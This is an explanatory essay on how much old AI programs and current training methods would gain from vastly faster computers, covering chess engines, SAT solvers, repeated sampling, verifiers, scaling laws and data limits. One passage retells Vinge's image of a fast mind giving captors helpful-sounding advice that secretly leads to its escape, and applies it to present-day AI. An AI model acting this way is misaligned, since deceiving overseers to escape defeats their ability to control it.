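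Scientific simulation could use far-future computers. A weather model divides the atmosphere into cells, and shrinking them from 10 kilometres wide to 10 metres, with their height reduced in the same proportion, would require a billion times as many. The model would also need time steps a thousand times shorter, so the total work would rise a trillionfold. Weather services cannot pay for chips on the scale that AI companies do, so a society that relied on such customers would probably take a century or more to reach far-future hardware, if it got there at all. Its AI developers could then rent the same computers.

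## The same program on a faster computer

A far-future computer could run an old program faster, or run many copies of it at once, but this would not in itself improve the program's answers. Some programs, however, can use extra computing to find better answers, by searching further ahead or by trying the same problem many times. How good an unchanged AI system would be on a computer a trillion times faster therefore depends on whether it can use the extra computing in this way.

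### A digit reader from 1989

In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues trained a neural network to read handwritten digits from American postal codes. It had only 9,760 adjustable numbers and learned from 7,291 small images, yet training took three days on a workstation. In 2022 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy rebuilt the network and trained it on a laptop in about 90 seconds, roughly 3,000 times faster. The rebuilt network misread 4.09% of the test images, compared with 5.00% for the original.

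Even that small improvement did not come from the faster computer. The original images seem to have disappeared, so Karpathy made similar ones by shrinking digits from a later collection, and he guessed some settings that the 1989 paper left unclear. Training for longer with the original method and the same number of images hardly helped.

Speed helps even less once the network is trained. It reads every digit with the same 64,000 or so multiplications and additions, and a faster computer only finishes them sooner. If the network mistakes a 4 for a 9, it will do so again on every rerun, and so will a million copies of it. Those copies could help a post office by sorting a million letters at once, but they would misread the same share of them.

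Newer techniques did reduce the errors. Karpathy changed how the training measured and corrected mistakes, shifted the images by a pixel to give the network more variety, and randomly switched off part of the network during training. Errors fell to 1.59%. Training took almost four times as long, which would have meant nearly twelve days in 1989, so LeCun's team could have made this improvement on their own workstation if they had known the techniques. Enlarging the training set to 50,000 images also reduced errors, to 2.74% with the original method and 1.25% with the newer techniques.

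Karpathy also tried an A100, a powerful Nvidia chip for AI, but it trained the network more slowly than the laptop did. The A100 gets its speed from doing thousands of calculations at once, but the network was tiny and learned from one image at a time, so most of the chip went unused. Processing all the images together might have made training another hundred times faster, but would have required changing the program.

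Today's AI would have a similar problem on far-future hardware, which would also get its speed from doing more operations at once. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it. Three hours of such work could not fit into ten billionths of a second, because light travels only about three metres in that time, which is too short a distance for a long chain of steps to finish. Most of the extra hardware would have to run more copies of the model or explore many possibilities side by side.

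### Chess engines with more time

A chess engine can use as much time as it gets, because there are always more positions to examine. In the late 1970s Ken Thompson tested how much looking further ahead helps by playing the chess machine Belle against copies of itself that used the same program but looked one half-move (one player's turn) further ahead. The version that looked three half-moves ahead scored only 4 points out of 20 against the version that looked four ahead.

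A chess program from around 1980, copied unchanged to a computer a trillion times faster, would probably have beaten every human player. Belle, a chess machine of that period, could already search eight half-moves ahead, and Thompson guessed that twelve or thirteen would be enough to compete for the world title. Each extra half-move multiplied the work by about 5.5, so a trillionfold speed-up would have let it search about sixteen half-moves further.

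The gains shrink as a chess engine gets stronger. In one test of Houdini 3, a 2013 engine, doubling the search from about 2,000 positions a move to 4,000 added 303 Elo points, enough to score about 85% against the slower version. Doubling it from two million to four million added only 79 points, for a score of about 61%. Hippke, who ran the chess comparisons described earlier, found that Stockfish 8 lost just 14 points at modern speeds when its thinking time was halved. An engine cannot do better than perfect play, and long before engines reach it, most games between good ones end in draws.

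Newer engines also have an advantage on newer computers if their programmers designed them for bigger machines. The AI researcher Paul Christiano raised this possibility in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, and proposed running old and new champion engines on both old and new hardware. The first choice for the old engine was Fritz, a 1995 champion. Hippke found that early versions of Fritz could not connect to modern testing software, so the test used Rebel 6 and then the closer pair of Stockfish 3 and Stockfish 13.

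Giving the chess engine Stockfish 3 eight times as much compute raised its rating by 189 points. Desktop processors improved by about that factor between 2013, when Stockfish 3 was current, and 2021. The 2021 version of Stockfish is 379 points stronger than Stockfish 3 on a rating list that compares many engines, and 631 points stronger in the Stockfish team's own matches between versions. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* therefore attributes 30–50% of the improvement over those eight years to faster computers and the rest to better programming.

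The result of the reverse test, running new engines on old computers, also depends on the kind of program. In *Measuring hardware overhang*, Hippke estimated that Leela Chess Zero, an engine built around a neural network, would reach a rating of about 3,000 points on a 200-megahertz Pentium from the 1990s. Stockfish 8 reached the same level with about half the compute. Some older machines could not run the network because it would not fit in their memory.

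### Old and new solvers on a logic problem

Chess might be unusual, but another group of researchers made a similar comparison with a problem from logic. A satisfiability (SAT) problem consists of a formula with many true-or-false variables. A solver has to find values that make the formula true, or prove that none exist. Engineers use SAT solvers for jobs such as checking software for security flaws.

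In *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020) ran three old solvers and three modern ones on a Pentium III computer from 1999 and a Xeon computer from 2019. The Xeon had a clock about six times as fast and did more in each cycle. Every solver had 15 minutes for each of 200 problems, and the table shows how many it solved.

| Solver | Year | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
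|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp | 1996 | 73 | 76 |
| zChaff | 2001 | 48 | 71 |
| siege | 2003 | 37 | 93 |
| Glucose | 2016 | 106 | 188 |
| CaDiCaL | 2019 | 98 | 190 |
| MapleSat19 | 2019 | 77 | 195 |

The old solvers on the new computer solved an average of 80 problems each, and the new solvers on the old computer solved about 94. Both groups solved 124 if we count every problem that at least one of the group's three solvers solved. Two decades of improvements in hardware and methods therefore helped roughly equally, with a slight advantage for methods.

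The averages don't show how widely the gains varied between the old programs. Siege solved two and a half times as many problems on the new computer, while Grasp solved only three more. The computer scientist Donald Knuth's version of the method that dominated in the early 1990s solved six problems on the old computer and four on the new one. It benefited from the faster computer only when a second program simplified the formulas first, and it then solved four problems on the old computer and 45 on the new one.

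This can happen because the work may double with every extra variable, as it may with every extra city in the shortest-route problem. *Complexity no Bar to AI* points out that there are many ways around such barriers. For example, programmers can accept an approximate answer. By 2007 they had found a route through 1.9 million cities that was within 0.05% of the shortest possible. They can also use random choices, or write a special program for the cases that matter in practice. But nearly all of these solutions involve changing the program. A frozen program can only use more computing, unless its programmers built in the other methods from the start.

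The experiment may understate how much an old solver could gain, because Fichte and colleagues gave every solver the same 512 megabytes of memory and tested no programs that spread their work over many processors. Doubling the memory for some solvers made little difference. They also found signs of the adaptation Christiano had asked about. MapleSat19 was the best solver on the new computer but the worst of the modern ones on the old computer, perhaps because its programmers had tuned it to modern hardware. An AI system from 2026 would not have been tuned for a far-future computer.

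### More attempts with a language model

Language models usually choose each token partly at random, so they can give different answers to the same question. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p, and N independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^N.

A model with a one-in-a-thousand chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 99.995% chance of solving it at least once in 10,000 attempts. More attempts don't help if the chance on each attempt is zero.

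A trillion attempts would give a 63% chance of at least one success even if p were one in a trillion. But the chance of success per attempt shrinks very quickly as an answer gets more parts. Someone hitting 26 letter keys at random would almost certainly type a particular eight-letter word within a trillion attempts, but would have less than a 1% chance of typing a particular ten-letter word. If a teacher confirmed each correct letter, the ten-letter word would take only about 260 keystrokes on average. Extra attempts therefore help much more when the model can check its work as it goes.

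*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) measured how well repeated attempts work when language models solve problems in mathematics and programming. A problem counted as solved if any attempt succeeded. On a collection of real software faults, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed 15.9% with one attempt each and 56% with 250 attempts. The best system of the time fixed 43% with a single attempt, so the weaker model overtook it by making more attempts.

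The results also show that a model's chance of success varies widely from problem to problem. Gemma-2B, a small model from Google, solved 0.02% of a set of competitive programming problems on the first attempt and 7.1% within 10,000 attempts. If it had had the same 0.02% chance on every problem, 10,000 attempts would have solved about 86% of them. Its chance must therefore have been much higher on a few problems and far lower or zero on the others. The model soon solves the problems that are easy for it, and further attempts then solve fewer new ones.

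Eight models from the older Pythia family solved none of these programming problems in 10,000 attempts. Brown and colleagues suggest that the models were trained on too little computer code. These failures don't show that the models had no chance of success. A model with a one-in-a-million chance of solving a problem would usually fail in 10,000 attempts, but would almost certainly succeed in a trillion. Given enough attempts, a model that gives every possible text some chance would eventually write every correct answer, but a model that has learned almost nothing about a subject would need far more than a trillion attempts at most of its problems.

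Even when a weak model can solve a problem, repeated attempts may waste compute. Brown and colleagues compared two versions of Llama 3, a language model from Meta, using the same total compute for each. The smaller version, which could make more attempts, produced a correct answer to more problems in three of four collections. In the fourth, which contained competitive programming problems, the version almost nine times larger nearly always did better. An owner of far-future hardware would often get more from a better model, even if the old one could eventually find the answer.

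### Recognising a right answer

A correct answer among 10,000 attempts is useful only if somebody can find it. Programmers can run tests on each attempted program, and the proof checker Lean can confirm a mathematical proof line by line. In these areas, nearly every increase in coverage produces more useful answers.

Without such a checker, most of the benefit disappears. Brown and colleagues tested the smaller Llama 3 model on 128 mathematics problems that asked for a final answer instead of a formal proof. Going from 100 attempts to 10,000 raised the share of problems with at least one correct answer from 82.9% to 98.4%. They then tried to select the correct answer by taking the most common one or by having another model score them. Over the same range, the method that improved most went from 40.5% to 41.4% of problems correct. The 82.9% and 98.4% figures are also slightly too high, because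 a lucky guess counts as a solution even if the reasoning is wrong.

Taking the most common answer stops helping because more attempts only make the vote more likely to match the answer the model gives most often, even if that answer is wrong. If a model gives the correct answer 30% of the time and a particular wrong one 40% of the time, a vote among ten attempts will sometimes be right by luck, but a vote among a trillion will almost certainly be wrong.

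Occasional mistakes by a checker can also limit how much a weak model gains from more attempts. Suppose one attempt in a thousand is correct, and the checker accepts every correct answer and 1% of wrong ones. Among 100,000 attempts, it would accept about 100 correct answers and 999 wrong ones, so only about 9% of the accepted answers would be correct. Ten times as many attempts would give ten times as many of both, leaving that share unchanged. *VerifiAgent* (2025) cites a 2024 theoretical analysis by Stroebl and colleagues, which likewise found diminishing returns from repeated attempts with an imperfect checker, especially when most of the answers it accepts are wrong.

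An obvious remedy is to use some of the extra compute to check answers. If a second checker had the same error rate but made its mistakes independently, about 91% of the answers that passed both would be correct. But two copies of the same model tend to make the same mistakes. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) found that adding language-model judges can make a wrong answer more likely to pass if the judges share blind spots. It also found that wrong answers from stronger models pass a fixed set of checks more often. *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (2026) describes other weaknesses, such as judges that reward certain trigger words and rule-based checkers that reject correct answers.

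More careful checking helps up to a point. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) tests a system in which one part proposes possible errors in a solution and another decides whether they are real. The system caught more of the wrong solutions as it used more compute to examine smaller pieces of each one, but the improvement eventually levelled off. A trillion times more compute would probably not help much beyond that level unless the checker got better.

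A model from 2026 on far-future hardware would therefore improve most in mathematics and programming. Many more attempts would very likely solve some of the open problems that OpenAI's model has not yet solved, provided somebody had stated them in a form that Lean could check. The model would improve much less at judging what a user wants or whether an essay is good, because no automatic test exists for either.

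### Vinge's fast dog

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) distinguishes the speed of thought from its quality. He defines "weak superhumanity" as a mind like a person's that runs much faster, and "strong superhumanity" as something beyond that. To show the difference, he imagines running a dog's mind at very high speed and asks, "Would a thousand years of doggy living add up to any human insight?" A computer that ran the dog's mind a trillion times faster would get through those thousand years in about 30 milliseconds.

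Vinge clearly means the answer to be no, and that seems right for a dog, but the argument doesn't apply to every program. Belle played better chess when it had more time, even though nobody had given it any new ideas about chess. It could list every legal move, it had a rule for judging the positions that followed, and it used each extra second to look further ahead. A dog has no similar method for geometry, because it can't produce even a bad proof and wouldn't recognise a good one.

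When it works on mathematics, a present-day language model is more like Belle than the dog, because it can write possible proofs and test them with Lean. On a task that it doesn't understand and can't check, it may be closer to the dog. The digit reader of 1989 would gain even less from speed than the dog, because the finished network doesn't learn from experience as a dog does.

Memory complicates the comparison. *Complexity no Bar to AI* imagines an ant with billions of years to live and galaxies full of notebooks. Such an ant might in some sense come to understand human civilisation, but the understanding would be in the notebooks, and somebody would have had to set the ant up to use them well. The same is true of a language model whose surrounding software stores its notes and retrieves them later. Software of this kind raised GPT-6.2 Astra to a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3.

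Vinge similarly adds that a cleverly rewired dog mind, run at high speed, might give a different result. The strictest frozen-program reading rules out such rewiring, but that restriction would be hard to maintain in a story, because the people with the fast computer would only have to write some ordinary software around the old model.

Speed matters much more for a mind that is already capable. Vinge imagines a person shut in a house by captors who think a million times more slowly. Over years of the prisoner's time, the prisoner could devise advice that sounded helpful but led to an escape. The AI of 2026 can already carry out long tasks on its own, so speeding it up greatly would change the world more than speeding up a chess engine or a dog would, even if it never had a better idea than it could have today.

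### A chip that runs one model

Taalas, a chip company founded in Toronto in 2023, already makes hardware for a fixed program. It builds a language model directly into a chip instead of loading it from memory. Its first chip, the HC1, contains Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model from Meta. CNX Software's *Taalas HC1 hardwired Llama-3.1 8B AI accelerator* (2026) notes that the chip's main drawback is that it works only with the model wired into it.

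An ordinary AI chip keeps the model's numbers in separate memory chips and spends much of its time waiting for them to arrive. Taalas avoids the wait by putting storage and calculation on the same chip. In *The path to ubiquitous AI*, Ljubisa Bajic, one of the company's founders, reports that its HC1 chip produces about 17,000 tokens a second for each user, nearly ten times as many as the best rival. He also puts its cost at a twentieth of a conventional system's and its power use at a tenth. At that speed, 10,000 attempts of 1,000 tokens each would take about ten minutes, even if the chip made them one after another. If the model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, those 10,000 attempts would almost certainly include a correct answer.

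The model became slightly worse when Taalas moved it to faster hardware. To fit it on the chip, Taalas stored each of the model's numbers in only 3 or 6 bits, which Bajic acknowledges lowered the quality of its answers. Users can still change how much text the model considers at once and add small sets of adjustments for particular tasks, so it is not completely frozen.

Bajic described the model as clearly behind the leading ones, but expected developers to find uses for answers that arrive almost instantly and cost very little. In August, AMD (2026) announced that it had agreed to buy Taalas and would combine the company's technology with its own AI chips. The price was about $2.9 billion (Tech.eu, 2026).

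So a market for old models on very fast chips is quite plausible, but it doesn't stop AI as a whole from improving. Bajic reports that Taalas can turn a new model into a chip in two months, and the company planned to follow the small Llama model with a mid-sized reasoning model and then one of the leading models. Its customers can keep the old chip for work that the old model does well enough and buy a new chip for everything else.

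## Today's training methods with far more compute

Developers with a faster computer and today's methods can use it to train much larger models, not just to run finished ones. Kokotajlo invented the Compute Fairy thought experiment to ask how far this could go with only the methods of about 2020.

### OmegaStar and Amp(GPT-7)

Kokotajlo starts with AlphaStar, a program from the AI company DeepMind that plays the strategy game StarCraft. It took about 10²³ FLOP to train but has only about 100 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), a tenth of the number of connections between neurons in a honeybee's brain. His hypothetical OmegaStar would be ten million times larger, with about as many parameters as a human brain has connections. Kokotajlo guesses that training it to match AlphaStar would take at most 10³⁰ FLOP. OmegaStar would then practise each of the 30,000 games in the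 online shop Steam for as long as AlphaStar practised StarCraft. The total would be about 10³⁴ FLOP, a tenth of one project's compute budget, and OmegaStar might learn skills that carry over from one game to another.

Amp(GPT-7) begins with a language model of 10¹⁷ parameters that learns from 10¹⁷ pieces of text, audio and video. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each piece of data, or about 6 × 10³⁴ FLOP in total. "Amp" is short for amplification, in which users write programs that call the model many times to split a task into parts, do each part and combine the results. A fact-checking program might pick out the claims in an article, write a search query for each one and compare the results with the claim. Developers then run 50,000 such programs for 100 million calls each, keep the best, vary them and repeat for 50,000 generations. Kokotajlo's other proposals use the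 compute for simulated evolution, brain simulation and engineering.

Kokotajlo put the total for Amp(GPT-7) at about 10³⁵ FLOP, but a commenter found mistakes in the calculation. Kokotajlo had counted six operations per parameter for each token, when running a model takes two, and had assumed that each call used only one token. If a call used a thousand tokens, the 50,000 generations would take 5 × 10³⁷ FLOP, or 500 times the budget. The compute left over after training would be enough for about 40 generations.

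Kokotajlo gave a 90% chance that the fairy's gift would lead to transformative AI, meaning AI with an impact on the scale of the industrial revolution. He would have said 99% if he had not allowed for other people's views and unknown problems.

The reviewer who complained that these examples leave readers to imagine the results compared them with a smaller search. Roughly the compute used to train GPT-3 would already have been enough to evolve about 1,600 programs for 1,600 generations, with 10,000 calls each. Nobody could say whether that is too few or whether 50,000 generations are enough, because nobody had measured how the abilities of such programs depend on the size of the search. This is a fair criticism of the 90% figure, which depends on how impressive the budgets sound.

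After talking to people who disagreed, Kokotajlo lowered the figure to 80%. Kokotajlo subtracted only about five percentage points for the possibility that language models' steady improvement with scale might level off, because some of the other proposals would probably still work. Another ten points were for the possibility that AI might have to train on long tasks to carry them out, which would use far more compute. The last five covered everything unforeseen. Kokotajlo included a shortage of data here, and expected it to delay powerful AI by a couple of years rather than prevent it.

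### What the extra compute has bought so far

GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP to train. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, was the first model to use more than 10²⁶ FLOP. *AI: AI Loops 101* (Parekh, 2026) cites a *New York Times* figure of nearly 10²⁷ calculations for GPT-6 Astra. By that figure, training compute has grown about three thousandfold since GPT-3, or three and a half of the fairy's twelve orders of magnitude.

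GPT-3 could write fluent paragraphs and simple programs. The models of late 2026 prove open conjectures and work for hours on their own. They use software much like Amp(GPT-7), in which a model splits up tasks, searches the web and writes notes for itself. Kokotajlo's guess about what people would build has held up well, and these systems needed far less compute than the fairy offered.

But the methods improved too, so this wasn't a test of frozen methods. *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, a study on the Dwarkesh Podcast's website, tried to measure how much they improved. It trained small models on different combinations of published training recipes and public text collections, using one of each for every year from 2019 to 2025. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the newest text gave the same test scores as the oldest with a twelfth of the compute, mostly because its compilers had filtered it better. Newer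 recipes reduced the compute needed by a factor of 3.7. Changing both together made training about 57% more efficient each year, or fifteen times more efficient over the six years, which is small compared with a three-thousandfold increase in compute. The study covered only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and much of the progress of the past two years came from later stages.

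The study also suggests that if we take "frozen methods" literally, a recipe copied unchanged from 2019 might fail on a far-future computer. Much of the work on recipes went into making large computers usable at all, because bigger training runs tend to become unstable or run out of memory. Even in this small study, the recipe based on GPT-3 became unstable on one collection of text. The scenario is worth discussing only if we let engineers repair such faults.

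More compute has also sometimes brought little improvement. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article from the AI news site Transformer, notes that xAI's Grok 4 learned from more data in pretraining than any earlier model, yet observers did not judge it markedly better than smaller rivals such as GPT-5. Some suspected that the other companies had better methods than xAI.

### The limit that data sets

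A language model's loss measures how well it predicts text, and a lower loss is better. The loss is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. A loss of 3.43, for example, means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among about 31 (e^3.43) equally likely tokens.

A scaling law predicts the loss from the size of the model and the amount of data. The best-known one takes its name from Chinchilla, a DeepMind model from 2022:

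L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Researchers find the other five numbers by fitting the formula to many training runs. E is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because human writing isn't completely predictable. Epoch AI's *Chinchilla scaling* found problems with the original fit, and *On AI Scaling*, a LessWrong post, gives a corrected value of 1.82 for E.

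If a far-future computer allows an infinitely large model, the N term in the loss disappears and the D term stays the same. The two terms are roughly equal when developers divide their compute well between model size and data, so without the N term, the D term can roughly double before the loss is back where it started. Each term falls roughly with the cube root of its input, so the D term doubles when the data is cut to about an eighth. An infinitely large model could therefore match an ordinary one with about an eighth as much text.

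*The data black hole at the center of AI*, an essay on the Dwarkesh Podcast's website, calculates a factor of about ten from the published values. It then compares this factor with the gap between models and people. People hear and read about 200 million words before adulthood, while leading models train on tens or hundreds of trillions of tokens, up to a million times as much. Larger models of the present kind could therefore never learn from as little text as people do.

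Developers could use today's training methods with far more compute if there were enough text. The usual rule for getting the lowest loss from a given amount of training compute is about 20 tokens per parameter. With 10³⁵ FLOP, that means a model of about 3 × 10¹⁶ parameters trained on 6 × 10¹⁷ tokens, several thousand times as much data as the largest amounts in use today. By one estimate, by about 2026 developers would be training on as much text as people have ever made public, and the amount of text on the web grows by only about 3% a year. At that rate, it would take almost 300 years to grow six-thousandfold.

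Developers can also reuse text. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) cites a 2023 experiment in which up to four passes through the data were almost as good as fresh text, and further passes soon added little. Eventually, more passes do harm because the model overfits, memorising accidents of its training text instead of learning patterns that hold elsewhere. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) adds an overfitting penalty to the Chinchilla law. The penalty grows with each repetition and is larger for large models and small collections of text.

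More compute can therefore produce a worse model. In *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling*, Baron, Berman and colleagues (2026) first followed an earlier recipe with 100 million tokens. The predicted loss fell until they had used about 10¹⁹ FLOP, then rose. In practice, a developer with a far-future computer would leave most of it idle and keep the best model. This is the best evidence for the frozen-methods reading, because AI could stop improving in this way while computers kept getting faster.

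### Two hundred million tokens and unlimited compute

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, looked for the best model they could train on a fixed amount of text with unlimited compute. They used 200 million tokens, about as much language as a person encounters before adulthood. The standard recipe, with larger models and repeated passes over the text, never got below a loss of 3.75. A model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million.

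Then they increased a setting called weight decay. At every step of training, it pulls each parameter slightly towards zero, so a parameter stays large only if the text keeps giving it a reason to. Developers usually set this to 0.1, but the largest models in the experiment did best at 3.2. With this and other settings tuned for each size, larger models always did better, and their losses fitted a simple formula:

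loss = 0.05/N^1.02 + 3.43

N is the number of parameters in billions. The formula gives a loss of 3.60 for a model with 0.3 billion parameters (the measured loss was 3.57), 3.47 for 1.4 billion and 3.43 for 1,000 billion. Going from 1.4 billion to 1,000 billion makes the model about 700 times larger but lowers the loss by less than 0.04. Kim and colleagues trained no model larger than 1.4 billion parameters, so the floor of 3.43 is an extrapolation from four model sizes.

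Kim and colleagues got below that floor by using the same compute to train several models separately and average their predictions. Several clues in a text may point to the right next token, and a single model tends to learn only one of them, while separately trained models learn different ones. Averaging just three models with 300 million parameters each was enough to beat 3.43. The average was also better when each model overfit a little, with more passes over the data and less weight decay.

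| Recipe for 200 million tokens | Lowest loss | Equally likely choices |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3.75 | 43 |
| Strong weight decay, one model of unlimited size | 3.43 | 31 |
| Unlimited number of 300-million-parameter models | 3.34 | 28 |
| The same, with settings tuned for averaging | 3.27 | 26 |
| Unlimited number of models of unlimited size | 3.17 | 24 |

The standard recipe would need about five times as much text to reach 3.17. That figure comes from extrapolating twice, first in the number of models and then in their size. But an actual average of five 1.4-billion-parameter models already matched the standard recipe with 3.75 times as much text.

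The models' abilities also improved. Kim and colleagues gave a small Llama model further training on mathematical text. Eight versions averaged together, each trained on only 4 billion tokens, scored 40.6% on three mathematics tests. A single version trained in the usual way on 73 billion tokens scored 39.2%.

Each recipe has a ceiling, but people with plenty of compute quickly found better recipes. Q Labs' *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) describes an open contest to train the best model on 100 million tokens with no limit on compute. Within a few weeks, an average of several models did as well as an ordinary model trained on ten times as much text. Baron and colleagues worked out how to adjust the settings as models grow and how many models to average. Their models' loss kept falling as they added compute, to under 3.20 at 10²⁰ FLOP, while the earlier recipe never got below 3.35.

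Weight decay and averaging are both old techniques, which developers of large language models had mostly neglected because they help little when there is plenty of fresh text. The frozen-methods reading allows these improvements if it lets people use what they already know. A stricter version could forbid any change of settings, but then there would have to be a reason why nobody with an almost limitless computer ever tries different ones.

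Still, these gains are modest compared with the increase in compute. Kim and colleagues expect the improvement to stay at about fivefold for larger collections of text. That is like having five times as much text, but training with 10³⁵ FLOP would require thousands of times as much. With human writing alone, the methods in these experiments would leave most of a trillionfold increase in compute unused.

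### Making more data

Developers can also use compute to produce data. Kim and colleagues tried a very simple version. They had a model with 300 million parameters generate text, then trained a new model of the same size on a mixture of that text and the original 200 million tokens. The old model had a loss of 3.57, and the new one reached about 3.43, as low as the floor for a single model of unlimited size. The generated text added no outside information, since the old model had learned only from the original tokens. One explanation for the improvement is that the new model in effect averages what it learns from the original text with what the old model learned.

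The original text has to stay in the training mixture. Several experiments have found that models get worse when they learn from other models' output, and Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) notes that purely synthetic data often does worse than a mixture with some human writing. Model-written text also contains no new facts about the world. If nobody has written down how a machine works, a model can't find out by rewriting the web.

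Reinforcement learning is a more useful way around the ceiling. The model tries a task repeatedly, a checker scores the attempts, and training makes the successful kind more likely. *The data black hole at the center of AI* describes this as a way to turn compute into data, since the model often makes hundreds or thousands of attempts at a single task and the good ones serve as examples.

A model that learns from its attempts avoids the main weakness of a frozen program. If a frozen program solves a certain kind of problem once in a thousand tries, it needs about a thousand tries for the next problem of that kind, because it learns nothing from its success. A model in training might improve to one success in ten, and could then solve harder problems that used to be hopeless. A faster computer speeds up every round of this training without requiring people to write more text.

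The results can be better than anything people have produced. DeepMind's AlphaZero used the same method to learn chess and Go, playing against itself, and became stronger than any human player at both. Forethought argues that data of this quality should be possible in other fields, because setting a hard problem and checking the answer is easier than solving it.

But the checker can't reward a model that never succeeds, so developers usually start the model off with human examples, which are expensive. According to the essay on data, each new skill takes at least hundreds of experts, who write sample solutions and explain their reasoning, and the companies that supply this material earn billions of dollars a year. A computer a trillion times faster would not supply these experts. Forethought adds that what a model learns through this kind of training still carries over only partly to other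 tasks.

The year the methods freeze therefore matters a great deal. With 2026 methods, the shortage of human text would hardly hold developers back in fields where a computer can check the answers, though they would depend much more on people in law or management. It seems unlikely that their AI would stay at the 2026 level in every field.

### Methods that need large computers

So far we have treated methods and hardware as separate, so that one could change while the other stayed the same. Some evidence suggests they are not so separate. It comes from comparing methods by their compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a better method reduces the compute needed for the same result. If a new method needs 10 units of compute to match what the old method does with 100, its gain is 10.

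Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, measured how much compute is saved by replacing LSTMs with transformers. An LSTM (long short-term memory network) reads text one token at a time and carries a summary forward. A transformer, the design behind nearly all present language models, can look back directly at any earlier token. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a fairly easy target, a loss 3.4 above the minimum any model could achieve. It needed 29 times less to reach a harder target, 2.5 above that minimum.

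Extra compute helps a transformer more than it helps an LSTM, so the transformer's advantage grows with the size of the computer. The two designs perform fairly similarly on a small computer, where a sensible person might stay with the one they know, but using an LSTM on a large computer would waste nearly all of its compute.

Most of the other improvements that Gundlach and colleagues tested cut the compute needed by less than a factor of two, and their gains did not seem to grow with scale. Together, they saved less than the product of their separate gains. An earlier study had estimated that better methods made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues could account for a factor of 3,360 at the training budgets of 2023. This is the product of a factor of 352 from the switch to transformers, 3.7 from dividing compute better between model size and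 data, and about 2.6 from everything else. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total might be only about 20, which is less than the improvement in hardware over a decade.

These larger numbers are much less certain than the measured ones. Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers with only 1.6 to 29 million parameters, and even smaller LSTMs. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* criticises an earlier version of the study for extrapolating its results across about five orders of magnitude of compute. Gundlach and colleagues also acknowledge that better settings for the LSTM might narrow the gap, since few people have tried to scale LSTMs up. The measured change from 7.9 to 29 is good evidence that the advantage grows, but the figure of 352 could easily be wrong by a large factor.

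If the general pattern is right, people with small computers can overlook good methods. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) gives the example of multi-query attention, a way to save memory in transformers. Its inventor tested it in 2019 mainly on small models, which had memory to spare, so the benefit wasn't obvious. It became important when models grew. Josephson's team measured a combined gain of about 3.5x from three improvements that work at any scale, using a small model, and estimated that the transformer gave a gain of 10x to 50x on large models.

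Researchers don't always need the largest computers to find such methods. Google researchers published the transformer in 2017, when training runs were tiny by today's standards, and a good researcher can often guess from a series of small experiments how a method will behave at scale. Scarce hardware can even encourage better methods. The Chinese company DeepSeek, which had limited access to advanced chips, trained DeepSeek-V3 in 2.8 million chip-hours, while Meta had used 30.8 million on more powerful chips to train a version of Llama 3.1. With a far-future computer, DeepSeek would have had less reason to use compute so efficiently.

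Faster computers would therefore make some kinds of invention less urgent, but they would also make existing inventions more valuable. Gundlach and colleagues point out that if training runs grow at their historical rate, an unchanged modern transformer appears to become about 63% more efficient each year relative to LSTMs. A society that stopped inventing methods could still get more out of the ones it had, as long as its computers kept improving.

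If people had stopped inventing before the transformer, developers would have to rely on older designs such as the LSTM. The LSTM's disadvantage would keep growing with scale, but the estimated factor of 3,360 would have to become about 300 million times larger to cancel a trillionfold increase in compute. However, an LSTM reads text in order, so it would gain less from a computer that gets its speed by doing many things at once, and it would run into the same shortage of text. Developers could still train many LSTMs side by side and average them. The result would probably be wasteful and rather slow, but quite possibly a better language model than any that existed when invention stopped.

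Researchers have tested and abandoned many designs on small computers, and Gundlach and colleagues raise the possibility that some methods make small models worse but large ones better. Anyone with a far-future computer could also rerun failed experiments from old papers at a larger size, without needing any new ideas.

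## How much computing general intelligence might need

If known methods improve with compute, it matters how much they would need to get past narrow AI. Nobody can work this out from theory, so researchers have turned to the human brain, which for most of the history of AI was the only example of general intelligence. They have estimated how much calculation a brain does in a second, how much it does while a child grows up, and how much all the brains in evolutionary history did in total.

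Two compute budgets help in judging these estimates. With the Compute Fairy's gift, a leading project in 2020 could use about 10³⁵ FLOP. The largest training runs of 2026 use about 10²⁷ FLOP, so a trillionfold gain would raise the budget to about 10³⁹.

### The brain's processing rate

The roboticist Hans Moravec started from the retina, the layer of nerve cells at the back of the eye, because engineers had written programs that do similar work, such as detecting edges and motion. He estimated that a computer would need about a billion calculations a second to match a retina. He assumed that the whole brain does roughly 10,000 times as much computing, which gives 10¹³ calculations a second. Christiano, commenting on Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), quotes Moravec's forecast that a $10 million supercomputer would reach this rate before 2010 and a $1,000 personal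 computer by 2030. The best graphics cards for video games had passed that rate by 2017.

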